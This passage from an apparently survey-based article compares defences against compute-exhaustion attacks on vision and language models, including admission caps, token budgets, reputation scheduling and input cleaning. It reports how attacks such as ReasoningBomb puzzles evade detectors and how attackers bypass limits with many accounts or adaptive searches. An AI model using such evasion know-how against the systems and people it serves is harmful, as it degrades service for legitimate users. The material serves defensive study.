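The admission cap alone removed most of the delay, but most frames were still late because the pipeline had little time to spare even without an attack.

TrackShield made tracking about a third slower on ordinary video, adding roughly 1 millisecond per frame. In a separate accuracy test, it lowered the tracking score from 57.6 to 56.5. This score is 100 minus the total of missed objects, false objects and identity switches, as a percentage of the real objects. The caps excluded something on 11% of ordinary frames. At a more sensitive setting, the defence reacted to nearly every ordinary frame and deleted every new track, and the score fell to 17.4.

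TrackShield's drawback is much greater during an attack. It keeps the tracker on time, but the defended tracker missed 12,047 of 12,075 real objects. Without the defence, the tracker missed 8,263 but also reported 189,508 false ones. Gu and colleagues argue that timely output, even if poor, gives a fallback system the chance to respond, but they did not test such a fallback.

### Limits on a shared server

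GateDrain overloads a cloud server by making the small models on users' devices unsure of their answers. The defence that Gu and colleagues propose against it, Bounded Escalation, doesn't try to detect altered images. It limits what the cloud accepts, and when the cloud refuses an image, the user gets the device's own answer. It has four rules, the last of them optional:

- Each client may send 0.69 images per second to the cloud, which is 1.5 times the ordinary rate, with bursts of up to five.
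- Authenticated clients may use all 64 places in the system. Others may enter only while fewer than 32 are occupied.
- Authenticated clients go first.
- All unauthenticated clients together may send about 15 images per second, with bursts of up to 20.

An attacker can get around the individual allowance by using many identities. In one simulation, 25 attackers posed as 250 clients, each sending only 0.1 images per second to the cloud:

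| Defence | p99, authenticated clients | p99, all ordinary clients | Ordinary unauthenticated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Individual allowances only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| First three rules | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All four rules | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The survey reports that the shared limit cuts p99 latency from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds and raises refusals from 2.8% to 52.1%, but these comparisons have different baselines. The 1.7 seconds is the latency without any defence, when the server refused only 0.8% of these requests.

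The 13 ordinary unauthenticated clients send about 6 images per second to the cloud and the attackers send 25. The limit admits 14.95 of these 31, or 48%, so the server refuses about half. The rules don't distinguish ordinary images from hostile ones. The latency figures cover only accepted requests. Gu and colleagues estimate that the refusals lower accuracy for all ordinary clients from 89.7% to 85.5%, because the device's weaker model has to process the refused images.

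In a similar simulation, a shared limit without the other three rules did almost as well, with a p99 latency of 94 milliseconds and 51.9% of requests refused. The other rules matter when the operator loosens the shared limit. At 32 images per second, authenticated clients had a p99 latency of 76 milliseconds with all four rules and 1,623 milliseconds with the shared limit alone.

### Limits for language models

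Controls on the length of a model's reasoning or answer differ in what they guarantee. This ranking follows the survey by Gu and colleagues:

| Control | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | The server stops after a set number of tokens | No response exceeds the limit |
| Statistical stopping rule | Conformal Thinking stops when the model is confident enough or unlikely to benefit from more reasoning | A statistical one, under stated assumptions |
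| Trained brevity | CoT-Valve adjusts the model's weights to shorten its reasoning | None, but reasoning is usually shorter |
| Instruction to be brief | Concise CoT asks for short reasoning in the prompt | None, and a hostile user can remove or contradict it |

The weaker controls can still save many tokens on ordinary requests. CoT-Valve shortened reasoning on school mathematics from 741 tokens to 225 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. Concise CoT shortened responses by about 48%. These results don't show how either method would perform against an attacker. A statistical rule may also fail under attack, since such rules usually depend on new requests resembling the ones used to set them.

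An enforced limit protects other users only if it is low enough. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, responses were limited to 32,000 tokens and 10% of the requests were ReasoningBomb puzzles. The puzzles took up 64.3% of the computing time, so each used about 16 times as much as an ordinary request. A limit of 16,000 tokens would reduce the computing time an attacker could use, but would also cut off the reasoning for an average Sudoku, which took 21,080 tokens in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

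Limits on an agent's reasoning, time or tool calls have the same problem. *OTora* (2026) warns that tight limits cut off legitimate long tasks, while loose ones allow slow attacks. If each step is limited, an attacker can also make the agent take more steps.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found few defences designed to stop reasoning that would otherwise never end. Methods for trimming redundant reasoning can break mild loops, but one of them looks for a fixed list of words, which an attacker can avoid. Another makes the model rewrite part of its reasoning, and the rewriting can get stuck in a loop too. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) later proposed RADAR, which tracks how the model's attention moves between the prompt and its own text, and intervenes when the pattern suggests that the reasoning is out of control.

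### Limits that providers set

According to Liu and colleagues, providers typically cap the tokens per request and restrict subscribers mainly by number of requests or subscription tier. Under a limit on requests, a one-line answer counts the same as a 30,000-token answer. Suppose a subscriber may send 100 requests a day and an ordinary request uses 1,000 tokens. An ordinary user needs at most 100,000 tokens a day, but an attacker who reaches a limit of 32,000 tokens on every request can use 3.2 million. Adding a daily limit of 300,000 tokens would leave the ordinary user plenty of room and reduce the attacker's maximum by 91%.

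An attacker can get around a budget of this kind by opening more accounts, as in the attack on Bounded Escalation. If the attack arrives through a retrieved document or a tool, the extra tokens count against the victim's budget. For a company that rents a model by the token, a spending cap limits the bill, but once an attacker has used up the money, the company's application stops working for everyone.

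### Ranking users by what they cost

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, adjust the limit to each user's behaviour. Their system compares every request's running time, GPU use, memory, input length and output length with the averages for ordinary requests. Users whose requests look normal gain reputation, and users whose requests look like attacks lose it. The server chooses whom to serve next by reputation, and each user's output limit also depends on it:

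limit = *L*min + (current reputation / initial reputation) × (*L*max − *L*min),

where *L*max is the system's maximum and *L*min is twice the average output length. With an average of 300 tokens and a maximum of 4,096, a new user gets 4,096 tokens. A user with half the initial reputation gets 2,348, and one with none gets 600. This is a soft limit. Beyond it, the server raises the score of the end-of-sequence token until the model stops.

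In tests on six open models, PD3F completed up to nearly 500% more ordinary requests per unit of time than serving requests in order of arrival. It also roughly halved total processing time. Zhang and colleagues say it performs comparably to ordinary scheduling when there is no attack. On five of the models it ranged from 20% faster to 5% slower, but on Llama 70B the same requests took 67% longer (7,916 seconds instead of 4,750).

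Reputation also cannot stop a first attack, because the server can compare a request's running time and output length with the averages only after the request has finished. Every new user starts with the full limit, so an attacker who keeps opening accounts could probably avoid most of the penalty.

### Detecting hostile requests

Detectors work well against attacks that look strange. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a filter for improbable text caught GCG-DoS, which uses gibberish prompts, but missed AutoDoS. Their own index detected at least 90% of the requests from each of three attacks on every model.

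ReasoningBomb's puzzles read like normal questions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 99.8% of them evaded a detector that examined the prompt, and 98.7% evaded one that examined the output.

### Cleaning the input

Cleaning is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the model processes an image. The survey includes some large effects. Resizing images adaptively cut NMS time by 90% on an attacked YOLOv5 detector. After a DeepSloth attack, DefQ, which removes some of an image's fine detail during JPEG compression, restored the share of images that exit the network early to 85% or more. In EVADE's tests, a general-purpose image purifier restored the normal number of final boxes under all four attacks.

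Gu and colleagues tested twelve preprocessing settings against GateDrain, including JPEG compression, added noise, blurring filters and random resizing. They first used attack images made without preprocessing in mind. Strong JPEG compression worked best, lowering the share of images sent to the cloud from 99.9% to 85.6%, still far above the usual 46.3%. An attacker who knows about the preprocessing can also prepare for it.

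They then included the preprocessing in the attacker's search. For random changes, the search averaged over eight samples at each step. For changes that give no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression, it calculated the gradient as if the preprocessing had left the image unchanged. With these adjustments, the attack sent at least 99.8% of images to the cloud under all twelve settings.

Preprocessing also affected ordinary images, lowering the device model's accuracy on them by up to 6.1 percentage points and raising the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points. A defence meant to protect the cloud could therefore give the cloud up to 16% more work from ordinary images.

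Gu and colleagues' results cast doubt on the DefQ designers' expectation that defences of this type would survive such attacks, though the group didn't test DefQ itself. The purifier and the resizing method have not been tested against an adaptive attacker either, so they would probably give less protection than their reported numbers suggest.

### Training and shrinking the model

Adversarial training adds attack examples to the training data so that the model learns to process them with little computation. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that it raised an object detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a small Jetson computer. In a BERT model with early exits, it brought the average exit under attack from layer 11.5 back to about layer 6, which is normal for that model. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points, a large loss for a defence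 that only restores the model's usual savings in computation. Neither result sets a maximum on the computation that inputs outside the training examples can use.

Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the answer, so each forward pass takes less computation. In one study of models for sensor data, sponge poisoning increased energy use about 4-fold without pruning and about 1.3-fold with it, though the pruned models lost some accuracy. Pruning doesn't limit how many passes a model makes, so a pruned language model can still generate text until it reaches its token limit.

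### Why enforce a limit instead of detecting attacks?

A limit can work without recognising an attack. If the server stops generation at 4,000 tokens, an attacker can't make the model generate 5,000. Detectors are open to evasion because attackers can study their mistakes and design inputs to exploit them, as the results on preprocessing illustrate for cleaning. The survey adds that a limit also harms ordinary inputs that exceed it, and that the extent of this harm depends on the threshold the operator chooses, not on the attacker's effort.

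That last point holds for a limit on each request but not for one that users share. An attacker who can't slow a system with a shared limit may still be able to crowd out legitimate inputs. Bounded Escalation's shared limit refused no additional requests without an attack, but during the attack it refused half the requests from ordinary unauthenticated clients. A larger attack would have raised that share. TrackShield's caps have the same weakness, because false objects compete with real ones for a fixed number of places.

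Even a limit on each request can do harm where ordinary demand has no clear maximum. An operator can estimate the most cars and pedestrians a street camera will see, but nobody can predict how much reasoning the next legitimate question will need, so a token limit will sometimes stop a model just before it answers a hard one. A limit that suits one setting can also fail in another. EVADE's test allowed at most 10 detections, which matched the most objects in any image of its dataset, but the same limit would discard real cars in dense traffic.

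Limits on separate stages also don't limit the total work. TrackShield showed this on BoT-SORT-ReID, a tracker that compares the appearance of objects. Its caps reduced tracking time under attack from 26.7 to 10.9 seconds per frame, and nearly all the remaining time was spent analysing the appearance of every detection before the caps applied. A cap between detector and tracker, like the one Gu and colleagues tested in *TrackFlood*, would reduce this work too.

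The problem grows when one stage can start several others. Suppose an agent can call three more agents, each of those can call another three, and so on for five levels. A single request can then cause 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 runs. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per run, the total could reach about 1.5 million tokens without any run exceeding its limit. The survey therefore recommends combining limits at each stage with one budget for everything a request sets off. It found no defence that guarantees a limit on this total for a whole system under attack.
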